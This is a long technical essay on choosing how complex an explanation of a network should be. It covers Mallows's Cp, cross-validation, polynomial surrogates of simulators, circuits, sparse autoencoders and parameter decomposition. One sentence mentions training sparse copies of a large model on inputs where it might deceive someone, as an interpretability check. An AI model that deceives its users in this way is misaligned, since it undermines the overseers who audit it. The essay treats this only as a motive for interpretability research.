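Cp ranks models by RSS + 2pσ̂². Leave-one-out has a penalty of the same form, but it estimates the variance from each candidate's own residuals, while Cp uses one estimate from the reference model for every candidate. In the cement data, the equal-influence version of leave-one-out gives 97.9 for x1 and x2, 100.1 with x4 added, and 126.4 for all four ingredients, so it picks x1 and x2, as Cp does.

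### Polynomial surrogates of simulators

Engineers have built sparse surrogates of deterministic programs for years. A typical program simulates a structure and may take a long time to run. The engineer treats its inputs as random, with known distributions, and approximates its output by a polynomial chaos expansion, which is a sum of polynomials in those inputs. With 40 inputs there are 861 candidate polynomials of degree two or less, so the engineer has to select terms.

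In *Sparse polynomial chaos expansions based on an adaptive Least Angle Regression algorithm*, Blatman and Sudret (2009) fit a sparse polynomial surrogate to a simulator of a building foundation on soil of uneven stiffness. Their algorithm adds polynomials one at a time by least angle regression, estimates the accuracy of each resulting set by leave-one-out, and refits the best set by least squares. If the estimated accuracy falls for two polynomial degrees in a row, this counts as overfitting, and the algorithm runs the simulator at more points. It stops when the estimated accuracy reaches the user's target.

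With a target of 0.95, it needed 250 runs and estimated the standard deviation of the settlement at 1.07 cm. With a target of 0.995, it needed 1,000 runs and gave 1.13 cm, the same as a direct simulation with 50,000 runs. This is close to the policy of fixing the fidelity first and adding queries until the surrogate reaches it. The surrogates weren't short, though, since about half of the candidate terms had nonzero coefficients.

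In a later paper, Blatman and Sudret (2011), in *Adaptive sparse polynomial chaos expansion based on least angle regression*, switched to a corrected leave-one-out error, which they describe as "inspired by statistical learning theory". *Polynomial meta-models with canonical low-rank approximations* (2015) gives a practical reason, which is that the plain leave-one-out error tends to be too optimistic, and multiplies it by

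(1 − p/n)⁻¹ × (1 + tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹])

where X holds the values of the selected polynomials at the n runs. For well-spread runs the trace is about p/n, so the factor is about (1 + p/n)/(1 − p/n). It is barely above 1 when runs are plentiful, but it reaches 2 when there are three runs per term.

*Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (Lüthen, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) lists the criteria found in this literature: k-fold cross-validation, leave-one-out, corrected leave-one-out, the Kashyap information criterion (an approximation to a Bayesian measure of evidence) and sparsity itself. Cp is not on the list, and the paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a deterministic simulator has no random error whose variance Cp could use.

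Even so, the list contains a hidden penalty about the size of Cp's. Lüthen and colleagues note that the correction factor was originally meant for the ordinary error on the fitted data. When p/n is small, the factor is about 1 + 2p/n. Applying it to RSS would add 2p × RSS/n, as Cp would if its variance came from the candidate itself. But leave-one-out error already includes that penalty once, so the corrected version adds roughly 4 × RSS/n per term, about double. That may be sensible when an algorithm has searched hundreds of polynomials for the best few, but it is a rule of thumb, not an unbiased estimate.

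The survey's benchmark covered 11 simulators and test functions with 3 to 100 inputs. For each, the team tried five to seven sample sizes and drew 30 to 50 new sets of runs at every size. They fitted surrogates with six selection algorithms and measured the squared error on separate validation inputs. The choice of algorithm and sampling scheme changed the error by up to several orders of magnitude.

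Only one pair of entries isolates the effect of the selection criterion. Both use an algorithm called subspace pursuit, one with k-fold cross-validation and the other with leave-one-out. On functions with ten inputs or fewer and small samples, the leave-one-out version came second of the six and the k-fold version was among the worst. With larger samples, the leave-one-out version had the lowest error in 42% of runs and was within a factor of ten of the lowest in 99%. On functions with 20 inputs or more, the leave-one-out version did poorly. So the criterion can matter a good deal, but the benchmark doesn't show that one is best everywhere, and it can't show how Cp would have done.

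Two further findings favour testing on new queries. Some of the best algorithms tended to underestimate their own error, and a cross-validation score already used to choose the number of terms is often too optimistic as a measure of accuracy. Lüthen and colleagues recommend a second, outer round of cross-validation for reporting accuracy. Someone who can run new queries avoids both problems by testing the chosen surrogate on them. However, the survey supports only the fidelity half of the argument, because its stated aim is an accurate surrogate from few runs, with sparsity as a means to that.

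### Fidelity to the network or to the data

All of these methods assume that matching the network is the right goal. Eshbaugh questions whether a close match tells people what they want to know. The experiments compare a network, a linear surrogate of the network, and a baseline linear regression trained directly on the data.

The first data set was synthetic, with y equal to x sin(x) plus a little noise. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units predicted y with an R² of 0.98, while the baseline and the surrogate both scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was also about −0.01, so in this case low fidelity correctly indicated poor predictions. The second data set contained real medical insurance costs, and the network was smaller. The surrogate's fidelity was high, at 0.92, but it scored only 0.67 in predicting actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and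 0.78 for the baseline.

In the third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and tested it on all income levels. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the highest incomes, but the surrogate's prediction error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller among the highest incomes.

In the abstract, Eshbaugh refers to "several cases" in which a high-fidelity surrogate did worse than the baseline, but the reported scores clearly show this only for the insurance data. Part of that result was inevitable, because least squares on the data gives the lowest squared error that any linear formula can reach on those data. A linear surrogate of the network can at best tie with it, though the size of the gap is surprising.

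The gap of 0.11 is suspiciously large. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored all three models on the same inputs, a linear correction to the network would explain 0.11 of the 0.13 of variance that the network left unexplained, raising its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That much improvement from a linear correction is hard to believe, so differences between training and test data, or an imperfect surrogate fit, probably account for some of the gap.

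The natural reply is that an explanation of a network should be faithful to the network. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and a surrogate that left the word out because it has nothing to do with religion would be a worse explanation, even if it sorted new posts better. Likewise, the surrogate that predicted better than the housing network among high incomes did so by failing to copy the network's errors there, and those errors may be what an auditor needs to see. This is compatible with Eshbaugh's conclusion that fidelity is informative about a model's behaviour but not necessarily about what makes its predictions good.

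The reply works unless the reader wants to know why the network beats a simpler model. The insurance surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and any advantage the network has over linear regression must lie in that 8%, because a linear formula can't express it. To study that advantage, an analyst could fit a surrogate with nonlinear terms to the difference between the network's outputs and the baseline's. This doesn't favour Cp over fresh queries, since both score a surrogate by its squared distance from the network.

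### When queries are expensive

The argument for fresh queries weakens as each query takes longer to run. Ten thousand runs take ten seconds on a network that needs a millisecond per run, but almost 14 months on a simulator that needs an hour. In *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) advise against methods that split the data when runs are this scarce, because runs held back for testing can't be used to fit the surrogate. They say small data sets are less of a problem in standard machine learning.

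Querying a network can also take a lot of computation. If KernelSHAP averages 5,000 draws of the missing features for each of 2,000 subsets, a single explanation takes ten million runs of the network, and a fresh test set of the same size would take ten million more. An outside auditor may have to pay for each query, or may have only a log of past predictions, which is the situation BELLA was built for. In such cases, the fourfold increase in queries needed to confirm a small term on fresh data matters, and a formula that works from the existing fit is useful. Even then, leave-one-out error is an alternative to Cp that needs the same single fit and no reference model.

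## The case for explanations built from the network's own parts

A surrogate can match every output of a network and still compute those outputs differently. For example, a person doing modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, would add the two numbers and keep the remainder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned to do it with Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Researchers understood the method only afterwards. "Add and keep the remainder" is a one-line surrogate with perfect fidelity to that network. It would do well on Cp, cross-validation and fresh queries, because they compare only outputs, but it misdescribes how the network gets its answers.

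Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, therefore want explanations made from the network's own components. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. LIME and KernelSHAP are fitted only to the network's outputs.

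The practical argument for explanations built from the network's own parts is that they can predict failures on inputs nobody has tried. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines how a small transformer trained on Python code decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One part of the network detects opening brackets, a second averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a third checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the network ought to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A surrogate fitted to short lists would not have predicted this failure, and new queries would have revealed it only if somebody had thought to try long lists.

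### What takes the place of RSS, p and 2σ²

Researchers build such explanations in three main forms. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that still produces some behaviour when the rest are ablated (overwritten with uninformative values). A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into many pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. Each form has its own version of the three quantities in Cp.

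| Method | Error measure | Complexity | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cp | residual sum of squares | number of terms | 2σ̂² per term |
| Circuits | change in the network's outputs, or loss on a task, after ablation | nodes or edges kept | penalty per node, or a target loss |
| Sparse autoencoders | squared error in the rebuilt activations | active features per token | penalty on feature strengths |
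| Parameter decomposition | change in the network's outputs when unneeded pieces are removed | pieces needed per token | coefficients in the training loss |

Cp sets the penalty for each term using σ̂², which is estimated from the data, while in the other three methods a person chooses the penalty. Researchers usually try many penalty values, plot the error against the size of the explanation, and prefer the method with the lowest curve.

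### Circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The benchmark takes m, the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, and defines

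faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(network) − m(empty)]

where "empty" means that every component is ablated. If the gap is 4 for the whole network, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty one, faithfulness is 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues test circuits of many sizes instead of choosing one. They limit circuits to 0.1% of the network's edges (the connections between components), then 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and plot faithfulness at each size. The score is the area between this curve and a faithfulness of 1, so zero is the best possible score. On Llama, the best methods scored 0.01 on the Mary and John task and 0.18 on a set of hard science questions. Random circuits scored 0.74 on both.

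This removes the exchange rate, but the score depends very little on circuits that a person could read. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits did nothing at 1% of the edges and worked perfectly from 2% would score about 0.015, almost as good as the best result on Llama.

Gao and colleagues took the other route and looked for one small circuit per task. They also made the networks easier to take apart. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, so that in their sparsest networks only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Most of the networks had eight layers and a width of 2,048. The team wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and for each task an algorithm learned which nodes to keep by minimising

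task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

A node is a single neuron or channel, and the algorithm froze every discarded node at its average activation. The coefficient c plays the same role as 2σ² in Cp. When c is at its starting value of 0.0001, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than that amount. But no property of the data determines c. A search program retuned it for each network and task, and the researchers set the more important quantity, a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

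At the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse network were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this circuit, an early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to identify its type. When the researchers removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

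The task loss measures agreement with the right answers, so it isn't fidelity in the sense used for surrogates, and Eshbaugh's insurance experiment shows that the two can differ. The quotation-mark circuit is still a remarkable result, since a person can check every edge in it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some further support, reporting that many single nonzero weights in these networks have an explanation of their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

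The drawback is that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They have also tried training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, using simple maps to translate between the two networks' activations at every layer. In a first test, they changed the sparse network's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, which became more likely to output the other mark. The sparse copy is also a surrogate, but it has to match the ordinary network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

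### Sparse autoencoders and description length

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons awkward units for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations with a much larger dictionary of features. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed vector and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a coefficient times the sum of the strengths. A larger coefficient leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

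One such autoencoder, for a layer of GPT-2, has 25,000 features. On average 65 are active for a token, and together they reproduce 93% of the variance in the layer's 768 activations. The obvious measure of complexity is the count, 65. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, prefer description length, the number of bits it would take to send the explanation to someone who already has the dictionary. Each active feature needs B bits for its strength and log₂D bits to identify it among D features, so

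description length ≈ (active features) × (B + log₂D)

With B = 7, the GPT-2 autoencoder needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. If another autoencoder also had 65 active features but a dictionary of a million, identifying each active feature would take 19.9 bits instead of 14.6, and the total would rise to about 1,750 bits per token. A criterion that counts features, as Cp counts terms, would assign both the same complexity.

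An explanation with fewer active features can even be longer. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of this explanation at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two parts of the formula instead of adding them. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, so their point holds.

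These totals leave out the dictionary because its bits are spread over all the tokens it describes. For GPT-2, the dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers. If each number takes 7 bits, the autoencoder would have to describe about 34,000 tokens before it used fewer bits than sending the raw activations. A computer can easily process that many tokens, but a reader who wants one prediction explained still has to learn what the 65 features mean.

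Description length also helps with feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently. An autoencoder can represent them separately, or it can use three features that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both together. Splitting always scores better on a count of active features because it lowers their average number, here from 0.20 to 0.19. But transmitting which features are on takes 0.954 bits after splitting, up from 0.938. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time, splitting reduces the total to 0.685 bits, and the combined feature is worth having.

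Ayonrinde and colleagues used the measure to choose an autoencoder for images of handwritten digits. They compared autoencoders of different widths at a fixed reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, while the features of wider ones looked like whole memorised digits and those of narrower ones looked like small fragments. This procedure needs no exchange rate, but someone still has to choose the acceptable error.

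But a short description can be made of the wrong units. Mueller and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features help locate the variables a model uses, such as the answer it is about to give to a multiple-choice question. They swapped the relevant features between two inputs and checked whether the output changed as predicted. On easy science questions with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, the predictions for the answer variable were right 70% of the time with autoencoder features, averaged over layers, and 82% with plain neurons.

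### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, which determine its computation, instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derived an early version from description length. Its setting α controls how finely the method divides the network, and at α = 0 all the pieces merge back into the original. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same three aims: the pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them on any input, and each should be simple.

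The newest version is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). It splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one pattern in the incoming activations and writes one pattern to the matrix's output. A helper network estimates which pieces the original network needs for each token. Training penalises the number of needed pieces and any change in the original network's output when the others are removed.

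Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, wholly or partly. Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be too easy a test, because someone could invent a separate piece for each input that produces the right output there, and label it the only one needed. The result would reproduce the network perfectly but would only be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues can't test every combination, so they test random ones and also run an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination it can find. The lookup table fails this test because the pieces invented for other inputs interfere when they are switched back on.

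The complexity penalty weights each use of a piece by roughly log₂(1 + number of uses), rather than counting all uses equally. A piece used on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to this part of the loss, while two pieces used on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 together. The penalty therefore favors splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and they don't claim that this penalty is the best one.

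They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 usable pieces, of which the model needed 205 per token on average. Running the model on only those pieces raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so it gave the actual next token about 21% less probability on average. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the explanation loses much of what the model gained in training.

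For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the same layers with transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation using sparse features. The network's own pieces gave a better trade-off between loss and size than the transcoders, whether they measured size by active units or active parameters. But this advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective, so the difference partly reflects how each method was trained.

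In their most interesting experiment, the researchers gave the model "The princess lost", and it assigned a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. They then searched for the smallest set of the model's pieces that would still predict "her" and found one with six. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. They also predict correctly when "lady" replaces "princess".

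When the adversary could switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" under this six-piece explanation fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out whatever stops the rest of the model from predicting something else. A second search, with the adversary running throughout, kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. So an explanation can consist entirely of real parts of the network and still have the fault this approach was meant to avoid.

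### The choice of ablation

Most of these results depend on what replaces the removed parts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit for the Mary and John task. The circuit's faithfulness changed when the test ablated edges instead of whole nodes, and it was lower when activations from other inputs replaced the removed parts than when averages did. Some reasonable choices of test give scores above 100% or below 0%.

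Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They paired circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the higher score also performed better on new inputs. In one task, the network had to complete a range of years with an end date later than the start date. When activations were replaced with those from other inputs, the worse circuit got the higher score in 4.4% of pairs. When they were replaced with zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuits were on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

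The second figure does not prove that zeros are a bad choice, because the behaviour test itself replaced the missing parts with activations from other inputs. A score based on the same replacement was always likely to agree with that test more often. The result for circuits found by four standard search methods is harder to dismiss. Even when both tests used the same kind of replacement, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

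Gao and colleagues defend replacing discarded nodes' activations with averages. They argue that unnatural activations should damage a circuit's performance much more often than they improve it, so the test is unlikely to overrate a circuit. They also found that swapping in activations from a paired input can hide necessary parts. In one task, both inputs of a pair used the same variable name, so that test would have missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. They admit that their circuits would fail stricter tests, which require that a discarded node can take any of its normal values without harming performance.

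Bushnaq and colleagues remove weights, so they don't have to choose a replacement activation, but they do have to decide how long the adversary should search. After 20 steps of its search, the divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. They argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since a strong enough adversary can exploit tiny effects that never matter in normal use. That is reasonable, but the 150 pieces in the "her" example therefore depend on how long the adversary searched.

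Surrogates have a milder form of the same problem. LIME deletes words and KernelSHAP substitutes background values, and either can produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Cp is calculated from the network's outputs on these inputs and does not correct for the mismatch.

### Explanations too large to read

Most people would not read all of a 150-piece circuit for one word, and that circuit comes from a model far smaller than any in commercial use. The published circuit for the Mary and John task has 963 edges in the version that Geng and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one still took a researcher about a day. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description.

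One response is to settle for a partial explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse copy of a large model on a narrow range of inputs, such as those where it might deceive someone. Bushnaq and colleagues propose ranking the pieces by their effect, so that a reader could start with the most important few and add more as needed. Both groups also hope that AI systems will do much of the reading. This would help find faults, but a person would then be relying on a summary, which would need its own test of fidelity.

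Defenders can also say that an explanation's length is a finding about the network. If a prediction depends on 150 pieces, a six-piece explanation is easier to read because it leaves out most of the calculation, and the reader should know that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no single level of detail suits everyone, because someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. On this view, how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation depends on the reader's purpose, much as LIME's cap on the number of words does.

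All three methods need access to the network's weights or activations. Anyone without that access, such as an outside auditor, can only use a surrogate and still has to decide how many terms it should have.

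## What the error variance means when a network's output has no noise

An analyst can't use Cp to choose the length of a surrogate without an error variance, σ². In the cement data this variance has an obvious meaning, because two batches with the same ingredients would give off slightly different amounts of heat. A trained network, however, usually returns the same output each time it receives the same input. The case for Cp relies on treating the random selection of queries as the source of error, while an analyst who tests on fresh queries doesn't need σ². The two views therefore differ on whether anything in a deterministic network can stand in for σ².

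### Running the same queries twice

Suppose an analyst saves 1,000 versions of a newsgroup post with different words deleted, runs them through a deterministic network and fits a ten-term surrogate by least squares. Running the same versions again gives the same outputs, and therefore the same coefficients. Cp penalises terms for estimation error, which is absent here because the network's output has no noise.

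The formulas agree. For inputs that stay the same, Arlot (2019), in *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics*, gives the expected squared error of a p-term fit, averaged over n observations, as

B/n + σ²p/n

and the best penalty as 2σ²p/n. B is the squared bias, which for a network is the surrogate's squared misfit added up over the queries. Setting σ² to zero removes the variance and the penalty together. Only the misfit remains, and adding a term can never increase it, so the largest model always wins or ties. Mallows's scaled error J doesn't even exist in this case, because its formula divides by σ².

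Software will still print a reasonable-looking Cp for a deterministic network, because it computes σ̂² from the residuals of the reference model. Those residuals come entirely from the reference model's failure to fit the network. For example, if the effect of "not good" on the output differs from the sum of the effects of "not" and "good", a linear model that includes every word will mispredict some outputs, and the software will use the average squared error as the error variance.

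Statisticians who work with engineering simulators met this problem decades ago. In computer experiments, rerunning the code with the same inputs commonly gives identical observations (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989, *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*). A companion paper, *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989), writes the output as a linear model plus a departure, Z(x). Traditional methods treat Z as white noise from measurement error. A simulator often has no measurement error, so Z is a systematic departure from the linear model, but the paper notes that people have sometimes treated it as white noise anyway. Applying Cp to a deterministic network also treats a systematic departure as white noise.

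Sacks and colleagues instead model Z as a smooth random function, so that nearby inputs have similar departures and the predictions pass exactly through the observed outputs. They tried this on a simulator of burning methane with seven inputs and 79 runs. With the departure modelled this way, linear parts with 1, 8 and 36 terms gave similar errors on 200 new inputs. But this doesn't help someone who needs a short explanation, because each prediction depends on all 79 runs as well as on the linear formula.

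### Where the randomness could come from

A deterministic program has no randomness of its own, so an analyst must introduce some before assigning a probability to an error. *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) describes two ways to do this. The analyst can treat the function itself as random, as Sacks and colleagues do, or choose the inputs at random. LIME already draws its queries at random, so they are the natural source of randomness here.

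Let τ² be the average squared misfit of the best possible surrogate with a given set of p terms, taken over the whole region of interest. A new draw of n queries brings a new set of misfits, and the fitted coefficients change slightly. If n is much larger than p and the size of the misfit is unrelated to the features, then on average

squared error per new query ≈ τ²(1 + p/n)

squared error per fitted query ≈ τ²(1 − p/n)

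The difference, summed over n queries, is 2pτ². This is Mallows's penalty with misfit in place of noise, so the substitution has some justification, but it changes what Cp estimates. In a textbook regression, Cp estimates error at the old inputs with fresh noise. For a deterministic network, error at the old inputs needs no penalty, and Cp with a penalty of 2pτ² estimates error on new queries from the same distribution. This estimate is approximate because τ² differs between candidates, while Cp uses the reference model's value for all of them. If the queries cover every possible input, as in KernelSHAP with few features, there are no new queries and the penalty should again be zero.

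Some networks do return random outputs. A language model that samples its words may answer "yes" to a prompt on one run and "no" on the next, and KernelSHAP's averages over random draws of the missing features also vary between runs. In these cases, an analyst can measure σ² by repeating queries. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, from an online textbook on surrogate models, recommends this for separating signal from noise, especially when the noise is large. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, notes that the average variance within groups of repeats always converges to σ² as data accumulate, whereas the residual variance of the largest model may not if that model is wrong. Sending 500 prompts four times each gives 1,500 degrees of freedom, enough to estimate σ² to within about 4% if the noise is roughly normal.

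When the network's outputs are sampled, Cp estimates how closely the surrogate matches the network's average output at the queries in hand, as Mallows intended. But Cp also assumes constant variance, which may not hold. A yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.25 when "yes" has probability 0.5, but 0.0475 when it has probability 0.95. *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity*, from the same textbook, describes noise that varies across the input space as common in modern data.

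Measuring σ² correctly can also leave Cp with almost no penalty. Suppose the misfit variance is 1 and the sampling noise, after averaging the repeats, has a variance of 0.01. A feature with no effect over the region will still correlate slightly with the misfit by chance. Including it lowers the residual sum of squares by about 1 on average, while the penalty is only 0.02, so Cp keeps about 89% of such features. They improve the match at the queries used for the fit but only add error on new ones. An analyst who cares about new queries would do better to estimate σ² from the reference model's residuals, which include the misfit as well as the sampling noise.

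Retraining the network with another random seed is a third possible source of randomness, and Cp is poorly suited to it. A second network trained on the same data may respond more strongly to income across all loan applications, for example. Such errors are correlated across queries, but Cp assumes uncorrelated errors. If retraining adds δx to every output, where x is one standardised feature and δ is a random number with variance v, any surrogate that includes x fits this change exactly. The covariances between outputs and fitted values then add up to nv for n queries. Cp would allow only v for that term, even with the right variance for each output. With 2,000 queries, its penalty would be too small by a factor of 2,000.

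The residuals from one network contain no information about δ, however many queries the analyst makes, so the analyst would have to train several networks. And the surrogate would explain the average network that the training procedure produces. That may interest a researcher, but an auditor usually wants an explanation of the network that is making the decisions.

### More queries, more terms

If the queries are the source of randomness, the number of queries controls the length of the surrogate. Take features that are standardised and uncorrelated. Adding a feature with coefficient b lowers the residual sum of squares by nb², and the penalty is 2τ², so Cp keeps the feature when

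nb² > 2τ²

Mallows's rule keeps a term when its t² is above 2. Here, the standard error in t uses the variance of the surrogate's misfit to the network. As the sample size n increases, t² grows roughly in proportion to n, while the threshold stays at 2.

Suppose a network has 120 features with coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a misfit variance of 1. The table ignores sampling error in the coefficients, keeps a feature if the two sides are equal, and leaves out the intercept. The percentages show how much of the variation in the network's outputs the surrogate would reproduce.

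| Queries | Features under Cp | Variation reproduced | Features under BIC | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 59% | 6 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 31 | 61% | 16 | 60% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 62% | 44 | 62% |

Surrogates still grow under BIC, because n increases much faster than its penalty of log n per term. If the features are exactly balanced across the queries and τ² is known, including sampling error changes the Cp counts to averages of about 29, 49 and 93, which still grow with n, but more slowly. The surrogate for 200 queries gets much longer because about one in six features with almost no effect enters by chance.

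The network and the prediction being explained are the same in every row. One analyst runs a script for a few seconds and reports ten features, while another runs it for longer and reports a hundred. The additional 90 features reproduce another 3% of the variation.

This weakens one of the main attractions of Cp, which seemed to replace the user's choice of λ, the weight on complexity against loss of fidelity, with a threshold from the data. If the loss is the average squared disagreement per query, Cp's λ is 2τ²/n, so the analyst still controls λ by choosing the number of queries, n. In this example, the analyst can leave out coefficients below 0.1 by running 200 queries, or only those below 0.01 by running 20,000.

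Defenders of Cp can reasonably reply that the longer surrogate is better supported. With 200 queries, the 31st coefficient is about half a standard error from zero, too close to tell whether it is real, so the small surrogate leaves it out. With 20,000 queries it is 4.6 standard errors away, and there is no longer a statistical reason to omit it. Shao describes polynomial approximation in a similar way, with the analyst able to include more terms as the amount of data grows.

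Shao's theory also favours Cp over BIC here, at least for accuracy. It sorts selection methods into three classes by how they behave as data accumulate:

- Cp, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation do well when no candidate of fixed size is exactly right.
- BIC does well when some candidate of fixed size is exactly right. So does cross-validation that holds out nearly all the data for testing.
- Methods with a constant penalty somewhat above 2 per term are a compromise, and do less well than the best class in either situation.

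A simulation with 40 observations shows the difference. When only the intercept and one feature mattered, Cp picked exactly those two terms in 59% of runs. A criterion close to BIC did so in 80%, and cross-validation that fitted on 15 observations and tested on 25 in 93%. When the true curve was exponential and every candidate was a polynomial, all six methods compared chose the largest polynomial in all 1,000 runs.

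A network is rarely an exact linear function of a few features, so surrogates are nearly always in the situation that suits Cp. The reply therefore succeeds if the goal is the lowest error. But it gives a reader no reason to want a hundred terms, and it works best when the analyst can't choose n, such as an auditor with only a log of past predictions. Shao's theory also assumes random errors with constant variance, so applying it to a deterministic network again means treating misfit as noise.

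### Misfit depends on the input

So far we have assumed that the misfit is about equally large everywhere, but it is a fixed function of the input, and its size can vary from one input to another. A straight line through a curve is usually too low at both ends and too high in the middle, or the reverse. The misfit tends to be largest at the ends, where a query has the most influence on the slope.

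If a network outputs x², where x is a standard normal feature, the best linear surrogate has an intercept of 1 and a slope of zero. The misfit, x² − 1, has a variance of 2, so Cp assumes that the estimated slope has a variance of 2/n. The true variance is the average of x²(x² − 1)² divided by n, which is 10/n. Cp would therefore keep the useless slope about 53% of the time, instead of the 16% expected if its assumed variance were correct. If x were spread evenly over an interval, Cp would keep the slope 26% of the time.

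Kei Takeuchi published a more general version of AIC in 1976 that allows for this. It doesn't assume that any candidate is correct, and it replaces the number of parameters with a quantity that depends on how the misfit varies with the features. For least squares, in units of squared error, the penalty is approximately

2 Σ hᵢeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the residual for query i and hᵢ is the query's influence on its own fitted value. The hᵢ add up to p. If the squared residuals average τ² whatever the influence, the penalty is 2pτ², as in Cp. It is larger if the most influential queries also have the largest residuals, and smaller if the surrogate misses mainly near the centre of the region. In the x² example, the correct penalty for the intercept and slope together is 24, while Cp's is 8.

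Some surrogates don't need the correction. If the analyst deletes each word independently with probability one half, each standardised feature is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1. The size of the misfit therefore can't vary with the squared feature, and Takeuchi's penalty equals Cp's on average, however complicated the network is. This favours Cp for text, although LIME's distance weights would bring back the separate problem with unequal weights.

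Leave-one-out cross-validation makes the correction automatically, because its total squared error is close to RSS + 2 Σ hᵢeᵢ² when the hᵢ are small. Shao uses the same expansion in a proof. Cp saves little computation, so there seems to be little reason to prefer it for a surrogate with continuous features.

Resampling penalties are another option. The method estimates how much a fit flatters itself by imitating a new draw of queries:

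1. Draw n queries with replacement from the n that the analyst already has. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the candidate surrogate to this resample.
3. Measure its average squared error on the original queries, and subtract its error on the resample.
4. Repeat many times, average the differences, and add the result to the candidate's original error.

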